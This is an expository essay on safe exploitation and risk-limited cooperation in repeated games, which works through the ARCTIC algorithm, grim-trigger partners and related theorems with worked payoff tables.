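The original method assumes that the agent knows an exact equilibrium strategy, which is realistic in small games but not in full-scale poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the answer back to the full game. The result is only approximately an equilibrium, and a perfect opponent could beat it.

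Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety from a lower floor, the worst-case payoff of the strategy the program actually starts with. Their algorithm plays this strategy until the accumulated gifts cover the full risk of a best response to the opponent model, then switches to the best response. It returns to the starting strategy whenever the remaining gifts no longer cover the risk. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise argues that traditional safety is too strict for strategies that are already exploitable, and requires only that adapting to an opponent not make them more exploitable.

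Lowering the guaranteed payoff would also end the deadlock in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent's starting strategy cooperates 10% of the time, its worst-case payoff is 0.225 per round instead of 0.25. The agent can keep cooperating at that rate without breaking its new guarantee, and on average it first cooperates in round 10. Against a constant defector, it earns 2.5 less over 100 rounds than it would by always defecting.

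### The price of acting on a belief that may be wrong

No accounting method removes the conflict between using a belief about the opponent and guarding against that belief being false. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures this conflict with two quantities. The missed opportunity is how far the agent falls short of the best possible payoff when its belief is right, and the risk is how far it can fall short when the belief may be wrong.

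In matching pennies, the agent's shortfall from the best payoff if its belief is right and its possible shortfall if the belief is wrong always add up to at least 2. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent is certain to show tails, and wants to fall at most 1−λ short if that is true, for some λ between 0 and 1. It must then show heads with probability at most (1−λ)/2. If the opponent always shows heads instead, the agent falls at least 1+λ short. An agent that ignores its belief has λ = 0 and can fall short by 1 whether the belief is right or wrong. An agent that trusts its belief completely has λ = 1, and it loses nothing if the belief is right but can fall short by 2 if it is wrong. Mixing these two strategies gives every combination in between, and no strategy does better. Li and colleagues also derive bounds for games that aren't zero-sum.

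A similar calculation shows that the agent gives up far more opportunity for each unit of protection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent believes that the partner will cooperate for the rest of the game once the agent has cooperated, but the partner may in fact always defect. The agent cooperates in round 1 with probability α, and if it doesn't, it defects throughout. Over 100 rounds, it misses out on an average payoff of 49.25(1−α) if the belief is right and loses an average of α/4 if it is wrong. At α = 0.04, the highest value that ε = 0.01 allows, it gives up more than 47 to avoid a possible loss of 0.24. This is 197 units of opportunity for each unit of protection, compared with one in matching pennies.

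### Paying for information

A first act of cooperation is partly an experiment, because an agent that only defects never sees how its partner responds to cooperation. Similarly, a poker program doesn't see an opponent's cards when the opponent folds, so it can't learn by passive observation whether the opponent folds mostly weak hands or strong ones, however many hands it watches. The program in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) therefore steers some hands towards a showdown, where the players reveal their cards.

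Guo's program chooses every strategy, including every probe, from a set whose worst-case payoffs are at most a fixed budget ρ below the starting strategy's guarantee. This bound holds whatever data the program collects and however the opponent adapts. The budget also limits how often the program can reach the situation a probe is meant to observe. Raising ρ never lowers this limit, and early increases raise it at least as much as later ones of the same size. For some situations, the limit is zero at ρ = 0 and grows in proportion to ρ.

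A first act of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma behaves in just this way, since the agent can try it with probability 4ρ.

Guo tested the method on simulated opponents with known weaknesses. One of them folded too often in the last round of betting. After a million hands against it, the program could certify an improvement of 0.692 by probing, compared with 0.485 by watching public actions alone. Guo's estimate of how many hands the program needs assumes a fixed opponent, but the safety floor doesn't. A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma may change its behaviour because of the probe, which is the aim of cooperating first.

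## How does a small accepted risk grow into full cooperation?

When a partner can see and match the agent's intended probability of cooperating, the agent can get back three times what it risks. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that risks 0.01 gets back 0.03 on average and can risk that amount next. Roman and colleagues call the risk budget "risk capital" because they liken the agent to an investor who keeps reinvesting the returns.

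### Beliefs about how a partner will respond

Standard game theory treats a player's belief about the partner as fixed while the player compares its own options, so defecting is always better in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Roman and colleagues instead use a *policy-conditioned belief*, a function that assigns a partner's policy to each policy the agent might choose. The agent picks the policy that does best against the response it expects. Since both players move at the same time, the agent's choice can't cause the partner's move in the same round, and Roman and colleagues describe these beliefs as a mathematical convenience. They are useful because the same formalism can describe both a hostile partner and a friendly one.

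Under the *adversarial belief*, p^A, the partner always does whatever hurts the agent most. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that means defecting, so an agent with this belief defects too.

Under the *cooperation-promoting belief*, p^C, the partner cooperates with probability β now. It later cooperates with probability β⁺ ≥ β if the agent's own probability of cooperating is at least a threshold x, and with probability β⁻ ≤ β otherwise. This resembles a belief that the partner plays tit-for-tat, except that the partner responds to the agent's intended probability of cooperating rather than its actual move.

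In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with this belief cooperates with probability exactly x if future payoffs matter enough. A lower probability gains it nothing later, and a higher one reduces its current payoff further without increasing the later gain. In the Stag Hunt, if β is above 1/2, cooperating also increases the agent's expected payoff in the current round, so it cooperates with certainty.

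### From 0.01 to certainty

The compounding is easiest to follow with a partner that defects in round 1 and afterwards cooperates with whatever probability the agent used in the round before. Both players can see each other's probabilities. With the running payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability α while its partner cooperates with probability β expects

1/4 − α/4 + 3β/4.

The agent starts with a budget of 0.01 and always risks as much of it as it can.

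| Round | Budget before | Agent's probability | Partner's probability | Agent's expected payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
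| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

The budget triples every two rounds. By round 7 it is large enough for the agent to cooperate with certainty, but doing so uses nearly all of it. In round 8 the agent must go back to defecting most of the time. The partner is about to cooperate, but the agent's guarantee has to hold even if the partner defects. From round 9 the agent cooperates fully, and from round 10 both players do.

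An agent that ignored safety and cooperated from the start would earn 0 in round 1 and 3/4 in every later round, for a total of 6.00 over the first nine rounds. The cautious agent earns 2.80 over the same rounds, so the risk limit reduces its reward by 3.20. This loss is 4.3% of the attainable reward in a game of 100 rounds and 0.043% in a game of 10,000.

The partner receives 0.03 before it puts 0.01 at stake and stays ahead from then on, so even a player that accepts no risk could behave this way. If the partner also risked its whole budget each time, the amount at stake would triple every round, and both players would cooperate fully from round 6.

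A smaller ε delays cooperation, though not by much:

| Accepted risk (ε) | Agent cooperates fully from round | Loss | Share of 100 rounds | Share of 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.20 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 3.20 | 4.3% | 0.043% |
| 0.001 | 13 | 5.27 | 7.1% | 0.070% |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 7.34 | 9.9% | 0.098% |
| 0.000001 | 25 | 11.47 | 15% | 0.15% |

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about two points to the loss. If ε = 0, there is nothing to multiply, so neither player ever cooperates.

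The same policy is slower in the Stag Hunt, even though nobody is tempted to betray a cooperator. A player who hunts the hare gains only T−P = 1/2 when the partner hunts the stag, so the budget doubles every two rounds, whereas it triples in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting from 0.01, the agent cooperates fully from round 13 and loses 8.1 points, or 8.2% of what it could have earned in 100 rounds.

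### What the theorem bounds

Proposition 5 of Roman and colleagues generalizes this calculation. It assumes that defecting is safe, that mutual cooperation is best for the two players together, and that the agent's expected reward in any round is at most v + dα, where α is the agent's probability of cooperating in the previous round and d is a positive constant. For the copying partner above, d = T−P = 3/4.

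The proof starts from the safety guarantee. In round k, the agent can put at risk no more than ε plus the surplus it has collected so far:

α_k (P−S) ≤ ε + (expected rewards so far) − (number of rounds so far) × v.

The assumption about rewards limits that surplus to d times the sum of the agent's earlier probabilities. If the agent always cooperates as much as this limit allows, each limit depends on the two before it:

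α_k ≤ α_(k−1) + Cα_(k−2), with C = d/(P−S).

A sequence that grows by a factor Φ each round satisfies this with equality when Φ² = Φ + C, which gives Φ = (1 + √(1+4C))/2. This is the golden ratio for C = 1 and about 2.3 for C = 3, the value in the running example. If the sequence starts at ε, it reaches 1 after I = log(1/ε)/log Φ rounds, rounded up, and from then on the limit no longer restrains the agent.

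Write V for the largest total reward available with the cooperation-promoting partner. In a game of n rounds with n at least I, the proposition states that every ε-safe policy loses at least

(I/n)V − dε(Φ^(I+1) − 1)/(Φ − 1).

Since V is roughly proportional to n, this expression hardly changes once the game is longer than I rounds, and its share of V shrinks toward zero.

The inequality gives only a *minimum* loss. No ε-safe policy can lose less, but the inequality alone leaves open the possibility that every ε-safe policy loses far more. Showing that the loss is small requires an example of an ε-safe policy that loses little. Roman and colleagues state that a policy matching the minimum exists when the expected reward *equals* v + dα in every round.

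In the running example, the probability of cooperation α grows by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) per round, instead of the 2.3 that the recursion gives. An agent that cooperates with probability α loses α/4 in that round, but the proof drops this loss when it replaces the actual reward with its upper limit. The recursion therefore still includes the budget the agent has just risked, which produces the term α_(k−1). In the exact calculation that budget is gone, the term cancels, and α_k = 3α_(k−2) remains. Holding back part of the budget doesn't speed up growth. If the agent risks a fixed fraction f of its budget each time, the growth factor λ satisfies λ² = (1−f)λ + 3f and is largest at f = 1. The table, with its loss of 3.20, thus supplies the upper bound for this partner that the inequality can't.

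The printed proof also has two errors. It starts the sequence at ε, but a risk of ε allows a probability of ε/(P−S), which is 0.04 in the example. Its last step leaves out the security value the agent earns during the first I rounds. For ε = 0.01 and 100 rounds, the printed formula gives a minimum loss of about 2.5, and correcting both errors lowers it to about 0.5. The main conclusion still holds, because the loss depends on the logarithm of 1/ε and stops growing with n.

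A more serious gap lies between the theorem and the belief it is about. For simplicity, Roman and colleagues set x = 1 and β = β⁻ = 0 here. Read literally, these values describe a partner that responds only to an agent that cooperates with certainty. An agent with ε = 0.01 can't cooperate with probability above 0.04, so it gets nothing back and its budget never grows. The inequality still holds, but no policy comes close to the bound. With a general threshold x, the agent needs ε ≥ x/4 to get any response. A tiny ε can compound only if the partner responds in proportion to the agent's probability of cooperating, even when that probability is 4%.

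### The algorithm, line by line

Roman and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called ARCTIC (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation). They use ε for both the accepted risk and the running budget, but here b is the running budget.

1. **Set the starting values.** Choose the threshold x and the partner's presumed current probability β. Set β⁺ = 1, β⁻ = 0 and b = 0, and set v to the security value.
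2. **Form a belief.** At the start of each round, mix the two beliefs, with weight 1 − b on the adversarial one and weight b on the cooperation-promoting one.
3. **Choose a policy.** Find the policy that does best if the mixed belief is true.
4. **Play.** The agent and the partner both act. The agent doesn't know the partner's policy.
5. **Update the budget.** Add the policy's expected payoff against what the partner did, subtract v, and reduce the result to 1 if it is higher.

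The budget here represents both how much loss the agent can tolerate and the probability that the partner is friendly. These are different quantities, and treating them as one has odd effects.

With ARCTIC, a small increase in trust can make the agent's behaviour jump. Li and colleagues mix strategies, combining a safe strategy with the best response to a belief, so a little more trust changes play only slightly. ARCTIC mixes beliefs and plays the best response to the mixture. With x = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in a long Prisoner's Dilemma always defects until b reaches 1/54, about 0.019, and then cooperates with probability 0.5. That puts 0.125 at risk, almost seven times its budget.

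The proof that the mixed belief is ε-safe assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. This holds for a single round, but the discounted total of a long game with δ = 0.9 can be as high as 10. According to a footnote in the paper, the guarantee then weakens in proportion, here from ε to 10ε. The pseudocode sets a maximum for the budget but no minimum, so one betrayal can push it below zero. The loss is small because an agent with a negative budget stops cooperating. If the agent starts with a budget of zero, its expected total never falls more than P−S = 1/4 below nv.

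The ceiling matters more in long games. Suppose two players have each cooperated half the time for 1,000 rounds, and each has earned 250 more than its security value. If one player then starts defecting every round, the other could keep cooperating half the time for another 2,000 rounds if there were no ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, it stops after eight rounds, however long the two had cooperated before.

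McCracken and Bowling used nearly the same update seventeen years earlier. Unlike ARCTIC's, their update includes a small allowance in each round, has no ceiling, and computes the expected payoff from the opponent's observed move. ARCTIC's last line refers instead to the partner's strategy, which the agent would have to infer in a real game.

### What happened in 100 rounds

Roman and colleagues first simulated the algorithm directly, in games of 100 rounds averaged over 200 runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC soon cooperated with tit-for-tat at rate x but cooperated very little with a constant defector. Two ARCTIC players built up their budgets much more slowly.

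Noise in the simulations is probably a large part of why the budgets grew at all. Two agents that both start with a budget of zero should be stuck in mutual defection for the whole game, but the simulations included 5% random action noise. If this means 5% of moves are reversed, a partner who intends to defect cooperates by accident once every 20 rounds on average, and each accident adds 3/4 to the agent's budget. At x = 0.5, that is enough for six rounds of cooperating half the time.

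Roman and colleagues then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, with x = 0.5, in an environment where the belief was true. The partner's reward included the agent's reward whenever the agent counted as cooperative, and otherwise was only the partner's own. The ARCTIC network had a single input, its current budget. For comparison, they also trained a baseline agent with no special belief, an adversary, and an agent that held the cooperation-promoting belief but had no protection against exploitation. The scores below are totals over 100 rounds.

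| Game | Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Baseline | 25.01 | 25.00 |
| | ARCTIC, initial budget 0 | 34.12 | 24.82 |
| | ARCTIC, initial budget 1 | 45.35 | 24.64 |
| | Unprotected cooperator | 55.21 | 9.89 |
| Stag Hunt | Baseline | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| | ARCTIC, initial budget 0 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| | ARCTIC, initial budget 1 | 73.36 | 24.60 |
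| | Unprotected cooperator | 98.66 | 0.34 |

The protection worked against an adversary that defected in almost every round. ARCTIC came within 0.2 points of its security value of 25, while the unprotected cooperator lost 15 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nearly 25 in the Stag Hunt.

The cooperation results are less impressive. Steady cooperation would have earned each player 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs make it possible to calculate exactly how often each player cooperated from the scores. Two ARCTIC agents cooperated in 18% of rounds, or 41% when they started with a budget of 1, while two unprotected cooperators did so in 60%. The result is worse in the Stag Hunt, where the plain baseline agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but ARCTIC lost nearly all of the gain because of its safety mechanism.

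The cooperation target of 0.5 explains much of the shortfall in the Prisoner's Dilemma. ARCTIC earns 34.12, about 41 points less than the attainable reward. Two agents that hit the target from the first round would earn 50 each, so about 25 of the missing points come from the target and 16 from the slow start. With an initial budget of 1, the slow start accounts for fewer than five points. Only the loss from the slow start becomes negligible in long games, because agents that settle at 50% cooperation lose a third of the attainable reward however long they play.

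Roman and colleagues write that an initial budget of 1 adds risk only in the first round. By the algorithm's own accounting, though, that budget covers eight rounds of cooperating half the time with a defector. The measured loss was still small, at 0.18 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.25 in the Stag Hunt. If some of an agent's partners are constant defectors and the rest are copies of itself, then on these scores starting with a budget of 1 is better than starting with 0 unless defectors make up more than 98% of partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or more than 99% in the Stag Hunt.

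Whether to have the protection at all is less clear-cut. With an initial budget of 1, ARCTIC beats the unprotected cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma when more than 40% of partners are defectors. In the Stag Hunt, it beats the baseline agent when more than 52% of partners are defectors.

ARCTIC scored 57.84 with the unprotected cooperator, which scored 46.72. These scores imply that ARCTIC cooperated in 49% of rounds, close to its target, and its partner in 60%. This is not evidence of successful reciprocity, because the unprotected cooperator cooperated in about 60% of rounds with every partner, including the adversary. It assumes that others will reciprocate but does not reciprocate itself. The best reply to such a partner is to defect, as the baseline agent did, earning 70.29. The trained agents therefore never met the kind of partner that Proposition 5 describes.

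The scores are averages over 300 games for each pairing, but each type of agent was trained from only three random seeds, and the tables don't show how much results varied between seeds. The scores are therefore good evidence of how those three networks play, but much weaker evidence of what another training run would produce. The large differences, such as 27 against 73 in the Stag Hunt, are probably real, but I would be wary of reading much into differences of a few tenths of a point.

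A similar mechanism caused almost no loss in a zero-sum game. McCracken and Bowling added theirs to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition and had each play 1,000 games against every other entrant. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher, and none scored significantly lower. Five of the original programs had lost more than they won, but all 24 won more than they lost with the mechanism. However, players can't both gain in rock-paper-scissors, so guarded players had no joint gain to miss.

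### Who can see the probabilities?

The compounding example assumes that both players see each other's probabilities. If the partner sees only moves and waits for the agent to cooperate first, an agent with ε = 0.01 has at most a 4% chance of ever cooperating, as the previous section showed.

It is just as damaging if the *agent* sees only moves. If the partner still copies the agent's probability exactly, it cooperates in round 2 with probability 0.04. When it does, the agent receives 0.75 at once and full cooperation soon follows. When it doesn't, the agent has an empty budget and defects, so the partner has no further cooperation to copy. The average budget after round 2 is still 0.03, as in the table, but it is now a 4% chance of 0.75 and a 96% chance of nothing. Spreading the risk differently doesn't help, because the 4% limit applies for as long as the agent sees only defections. In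 a game of 10,000 rounds, the agent earns about 2,700 on average out of 7,500, a loss of 64%, compared with 0.04% when both players can see the probabilities.

Are there players who can see each other's intentions? Roman and colleagues took their inspiration from research on "translucent" players, who believe that others may detect a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why people cooperate in one-off games with strangers. In their model, a player who intends to cooperate thinks that if it switches to defecting, the partner will notice with some probability and defect as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is then rational if and only if

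(probability of detection) × (probability that the partner cooperates) × (benefit to the receiver) > (cost to the giver).

With the running payoffs, the benefit is 3/4 and the cost is 1/4, so the probability of detection times the probability that the partner cooperates must exceed 1/3. A 34% chance of detection is enough if the partner is sure to cooperate, but even certain detection is not enough if the partner is expected to defect. Translucency can therefore sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to be the first to cooperate with a partner who defects in round 1.

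The model also requires only that people *believe* they are transparent. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which people overestimated how well others could read them and liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They suggest that people carry this belief over from daily life into anonymous laboratory games, where it is arguably wrong. A mistaken belief may be enough to explain why someone cooperates, but it isn't enough for the compounding example, because the budget there grows only if the partner actually responds.

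More recent agents try to predict a partner's response from the partner's past moves. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent that has no access to its partner's policy or rewards. A network summarizes the partner from the history of play and uses that summary to predict how the partner would respond to each action the agent might take. This prediction is in effect a policy-conditioned belief learned from data. The agent then estimates how good each outcome would be for the partner by swapping the roles in its own value estimates, which requires both players to have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes.

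The agent uses these estimates to learn a cooperative policy, which adds the partner's estimated value to its own, and a defecting policy, which subtracts the partner's value from its own. It switches between the two based on a running measure of how cooperative the partner has been. In tests that included the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, a single agent of this kind induced cooperation in standard learning agents that would otherwise have ended up defecting, even while both were still learning. Morri and colleagues show that cooperation doesn't require visible intentions, but an agent needs experience with a partner to learn how that partner responds, and a tiny budget leaves an ε-safe agent little room to gain it.

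If the players can divide the stakes, they don't need to observe probabilities. The agent can give away 4% of the good, for example, instead of giving all of it with probability 0.04. The agent still loses 0.01 and the partner still gains 0.03, but now both can see the gift. When the partner returns 4%, the agent has 0.03 for certain and can give 12% next. The whole table then applies to ordinary visible moves.

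This is close to "starting small", which economists have studied in theory and in the laboratory. *One Step at a Time* (2020) finds in an experiment that gradually raising the stakes can help groups coordinate when the final stakes are high. But success at low stakes doesn't always carry over. In an earlier two-round Prisoner's Dilemma that the paper reviews, cooperation was low in the high-stakes round.

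### Slower and less generous partners

The copying partner fully matches the agent's probability in the next round. If it took ten rounds to respond, the budget would triple every eleven rounds instead of every two, and growing from 0.01 to 0.27 would take 33 rounds instead of six. That delay is trivial in a game of 10,000 rounds, but it takes up a third of a game of 100.

A partner's generosity matters more than its speed. If the partner's probability of cooperating is g times the agent's previous probability, each unit the agent risks returns 3g units. The budget therefore grows only if g is above 1/3. Below that, each investment shrinks the budget, and cooperation never develops. In the Stag Hunt, building the budget this way requires g above 1/2.

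The payoffs also affect how fast the budget grows. Suppose each player's cooperation still lowers its own payoff by 1/4 but raises the other's by only 0.275. The budget then grows by 10% every two rounds, and an agent that starts with 0.01 needs 68 rounds before its budget allows it to cooperate with certainty.

The agent also has to know its security value, v, because even an error of 0.01 is repeated every round. If v is 0.25, an agent that believes it is 0.24 wrongly adds 0.01 to its budget each time both players defect. It then cooperates 4% of the time with a constant defector and loses 100 points over 10,000 rounds. If the agent believes v is 0.26, its budget shrinks during mutual defection, and it may never use the risk it was allowed. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowing this value and on a clear definition of cooperation, and that both are harder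 to obtain in larger environments. The agent would also have to calculate the lower floor that Jeary and Turrini use.

Even with every quantity known, the agent can't use the budget to tell a fair partner from one that gives back just enough to make the budget grow. If a partner returns 40% of the agent's cooperation, the budget grows by a fifth every two rounds. The agent therefore ends up in the kind of unfair arrangement that Roman and colleagues concede their method allows, and loses 60% of what fair cooperation would earn, however long the game lasts.

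## What happens if the partner does not forgive?

In every example so far where the lost share became small, the partner resumed cooperating soon after the agent started to cooperate. A partner playing grim trigger never resumes after a defection, so even a one-round cautious start ends cooperation for good.

### One defection against grim trigger

Once it has defected, the agent does best to keep defecting. It earns T once and P in every later round, instead of the R per round it would have earned by cooperating from the start. Its loss is

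nR − T − (n−1)P = n(R−P) − (T−P),

or n/2 − 3/4 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares this with tit-for-tat, where an agent that defects once and then cooperates loses 1/2.

| Rounds (n) | Attainable reward | Loss, grim trigger | Lost share | Loss, tit-for-tat | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 49.25 | 65.7% | 0.5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 4,999.25 | 66.7% | 0.5 | 0.0067% |
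| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 499,999.25 | 66.7% | 0.5 | 0.000067% |

With grim trigger, the share settles at two thirds (three quarters in the Stag Hunt). An agent that defects in the first ten rounds and then always cooperates does even worse, because it earns a total of 3.25 however long the game is.

A safety guarantee makes this loss almost unavoidable. An agent with ε = 0.01 has at least a 96% chance of setting off grim trigger in round 1. Its expected lost share is about 64% in any long game.

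This doesn't contradict the theorem of Roman and colleagues, which gives only a minimum loss, attainable with a partner that responds to the agent's previous move. Their cooperation-promoting belief is closer to grim trigger because, as they define it, the agent's choice in the coming round determines how much the partner cooperates in *all* later rounds. But their algorithm forms the same belief again in the next round, as if the earlier choice had determined nothing. The agent therefore treats every round as a new chance, which is correct with tit-for-tat but not with grim trigger.

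### The alternation trap

An agent can also lose a fixed share of its reward to a forgiving partner. Suppose it defects once against tit-for-tat and from then on copies its partner's last move:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Agent's payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each player keeps defecting in response to the other's previous defection. The agent averages (T+S)/2 = 1/2 per round instead of 3/4, so it loses a third of the attainable reward however long the game lasts. If the agent defects twice before it starts copying, both players defect forever, and the lost share is again close to two thirds.

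To escape, the agent must cooperate once when the partner's last move was a defection. If it does so in round 3 of the table, it earns 3/4 instead of 1, and both players cooperate from then on. If it does so during the mutual defection that follows two opening defections, it earns 0 instead of 1/4 for one round. In both cases the agent loses 1/4 and gains back more than that in the next round.

Mistakes cause the same trouble. If two players copy each other's last move and each occasionally makes a wrong move, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, provided the game is long enough to contain many mistakes. Each then averages 1/2, however rare the mistakes are.

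### How many grim partners make caution a bad bet?

The following is a calculation, not a measurement. An agent meets a random partner for n rounds. A fraction a of partners always defect and a fraction g play grim trigger. The agent wants the highest expected total and chooses between cooperating and defecting in round 1. The calculation makes three further assumptions:

- If the agent opens with cooperation and the partner defects, the agent defects from then on. It therefore loses only P−S to a partner who always defects.
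- If the agent opens with defection and the partner plays grim trigger, the agent also defects from then on.
- With all other partners, both openings earn the same.

Opening with defection then saves a(P−S) on average and loses about g·n(R−P), so it is the worse choice when

g > a(P−S) / (n(R−P)).

With a = 1/2 and n = 1,000, the threshold is (1/8)/500, or one partner in 4,000. It is one in 400 for 100 rounds and one in 40,000 for 10,000 rounds. A longer game makes caution harder to justify because the agent still saves only 1/4 against a defector, while its loss against grim trigger grows with the number of rounds.

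The third assumption matters most. If all the other partners always cooperate, the opening defection earns an extra 1/4 from each of them, and the threshold doubles to about one in 2,000. If they all play tit-for-tat, caution is worse even with no grim partners, because on average it saves 1/8 against the defectors and loses 1/4 against the rest. When 80% of partners are defectors and nearly all the others play tit-for-tat, caution is better only if fewer than about one partner in 5,000 is grim.

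The first assumption favours cooperation. Some partners may defect in round 1 by accident or out of their own caution, and an agent that gives up on them immediately would lose a long partnership.

An ε-safe agent can't act on this calculation unless ε is at least 1/4, because its guarantee has to hold against the worst partner, however rare that partner is.

### Forgiveness within a bounded time

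*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, by de Farias and Megiddo, gives an early answer to the question of how forgiving a partner has to be. It considers an agent that has a set of strategies, called experts, and wants to do as well as the best of them would have done alone.

Against some opponents, an agent cannot recover from the wrong opening moves. For example, an opponent might let the agent win every later round if its opening moves match a secret sequence, and otherwise play at random forever. If the sequence has ten moves and each round has two options, the agent's only guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

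De Farias and Megiddo therefore assume that the opponent is *flexible*. For each of the agent's strategies there must be a value μ such that, whatever has happened before, the average payoff from following that strategy for the next s rounds differs from μ by at most c/s^τ in expectation. The constants c and τ, with τ above 1/4, must be the same for every history, so the limit on the damage from past behaviour shrinks at the same rate whatever that behaviour was.

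Tit-for-tat is flexible. An agent that starts cooperating with it loses at most the first round's payoff, so its average over s rounds is within (3/4)/s of 3/4. After 75 rounds the gap is at most 0.01. Grim trigger isn't flexible, because steady cooperation earns 3/4 per round before the agent's first defection and 0 afterwards, so no single μ fits both cases.

Flexible partners can still be slow. With c = 1 and τ = 0.3, the agent may need about 2,150 rounds before its average is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of μ. In a game of 1,000 rounds, such a partner may be no better than an unforgiving one.

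Against a flexible opponent, an algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo earns at least as much in the long run as the best available strategy. It follows one strategy for a block of rounds, uses a longer block each time it returns to that strategy, and evaluates each strategy only by what it earned while in use. The longer blocks give the opponent time to respond. Against tit-for-tat, when it can choose only constant cooperation or constant defection, the algorithm learns to cooperate.

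De Farias and Megiddo also give a test for partners that work like machines with a finite number of internal states. Such a partner is flexible if play always ends up in the same set of recurring states, wherever it began. Grim trigger fails because it has two states, "cooperate" and "punish", and if the agent always cooperates, the partner stays forever in whichever state it started in. A small chance of leaving the "punish" state is enough to pass. Suppose the partner forgives with probability 1% after each round in which the agent cooperates. An agent that defects once and then keeps cooperating waits 100 rounds on average to be forgiven and loses about 75 units of reward, or 1% of the attainable reward in a game of 10,000 rounds.

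### What a safe agent can afford

An agent with a safety guarantee can't wait that long. If it is perfectly safe, the gift of 3/4 from its opening defection lets it cooperate only three times without return, so its chance of getting the partner with 1% forgiveness to cooperate is about 3%.

The limit is just as tight with a partner that forgives on a schedule. Suppose the partner resumes cooperation only after the agent has cooperated f times in a row, so that f = 1 is tit-for-tat. A perfectly safe agent defects in round 1 and then cooperates whenever its budget allows it to do so with certainty:

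| f | What happens | Lost share in a long game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate from round 3 | Near 0 |
| 2 | Both cooperate from round 4 | Near 0 |
| 3 | The agent's budget is empty when the partner returns in round 5, so it defects and the punishment starts again | 67% |
| 4 or more | The agent's budget runs out before the partner returns, and both defect forever | 67% |

When f = 3, the agent's payoffs repeat as 1, 0, 0, 0, which averages exactly its security value.

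The agent can do somewhat better by randomizing. If f = 9, it needs ten consecutive acts of cooperation, which would put 2.5 at risk. It can attempt this with probability 30% and otherwise keep defecting, which keeps its expected exposure at 0.75. The expected lost share is then about 47%.

If an agent can keep cooperating for as long as it takes, it is therefore enough for its partner to forgive within a bounded time. A perfectly safe agent also needs the punishment to end before its gifts run out, which in this example means after two rounds.

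### Forgiveness without a deadline

Some sensible partners forgive eventually but not within any fixed time. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, a player assumes the other will choose each action as often as in the past, and plays the best response to that. In the Stag Hunt, such a partner hunts the stag only if the agent has cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds. After 100 opening defections, the agent has to cooperate about 100 times before the partner does too. This loses about 175 units of reward, or 1.75% of what is attainable in 10,000 rounds. After 1,000 defections, the wait would be about 1,000 rounds.

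Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call a partner *open-ended* if past play does not affect the long-run average payoff that the agent eventually earns from any fixed strategy. The definition sets no limit on how long the effects of past play take to fade. Every flexible partner is open-ended, but some open-ended partners, such as those using fictitious play, are not always flexible.

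If an agent knows that cooperation is the right strategy, an open-ended partner is harmless in the long run. The agent can defect any fixed number of times at the start, then cooperate forever and still get the full long-run average payoff. But a learner has to find out which strategy to commit to, and it can't know how long it must try each one to judge it fairly.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learner can always overcome this difficulty. In their game, each player has N actions, with N at least 3. Both earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner that keeps its average payoff below that of the best fixed action by at least

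½[(N−2)/N − δ′]²

per round, where δ′ is an arbitrarily small constant. Leaving out δ′, the shortfall is at least 0.056 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. It is a shortfall in the long-run average, so a longer game doesn't reduce it.

The proof separates learners that eventually settle on one action from learners that never stop switching. It starts with a partner that plays at random, so every action earns 1/N.

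A learner that settles on one action will, with high probability, have done so by a round that the partner can calculate. At least one of the N actions, which we can call the neglected action, has a chance of no more than 1/N of being the learner's final choice. The partner plays at random until the calculated round. After that, it matches the neglected action whenever the learner has just used it, and otherwise continues at random. A learner that has settled on any other action never sees this response. With ten actions, the learner averages at most about 0.2, while the neglected action would have earned 1.

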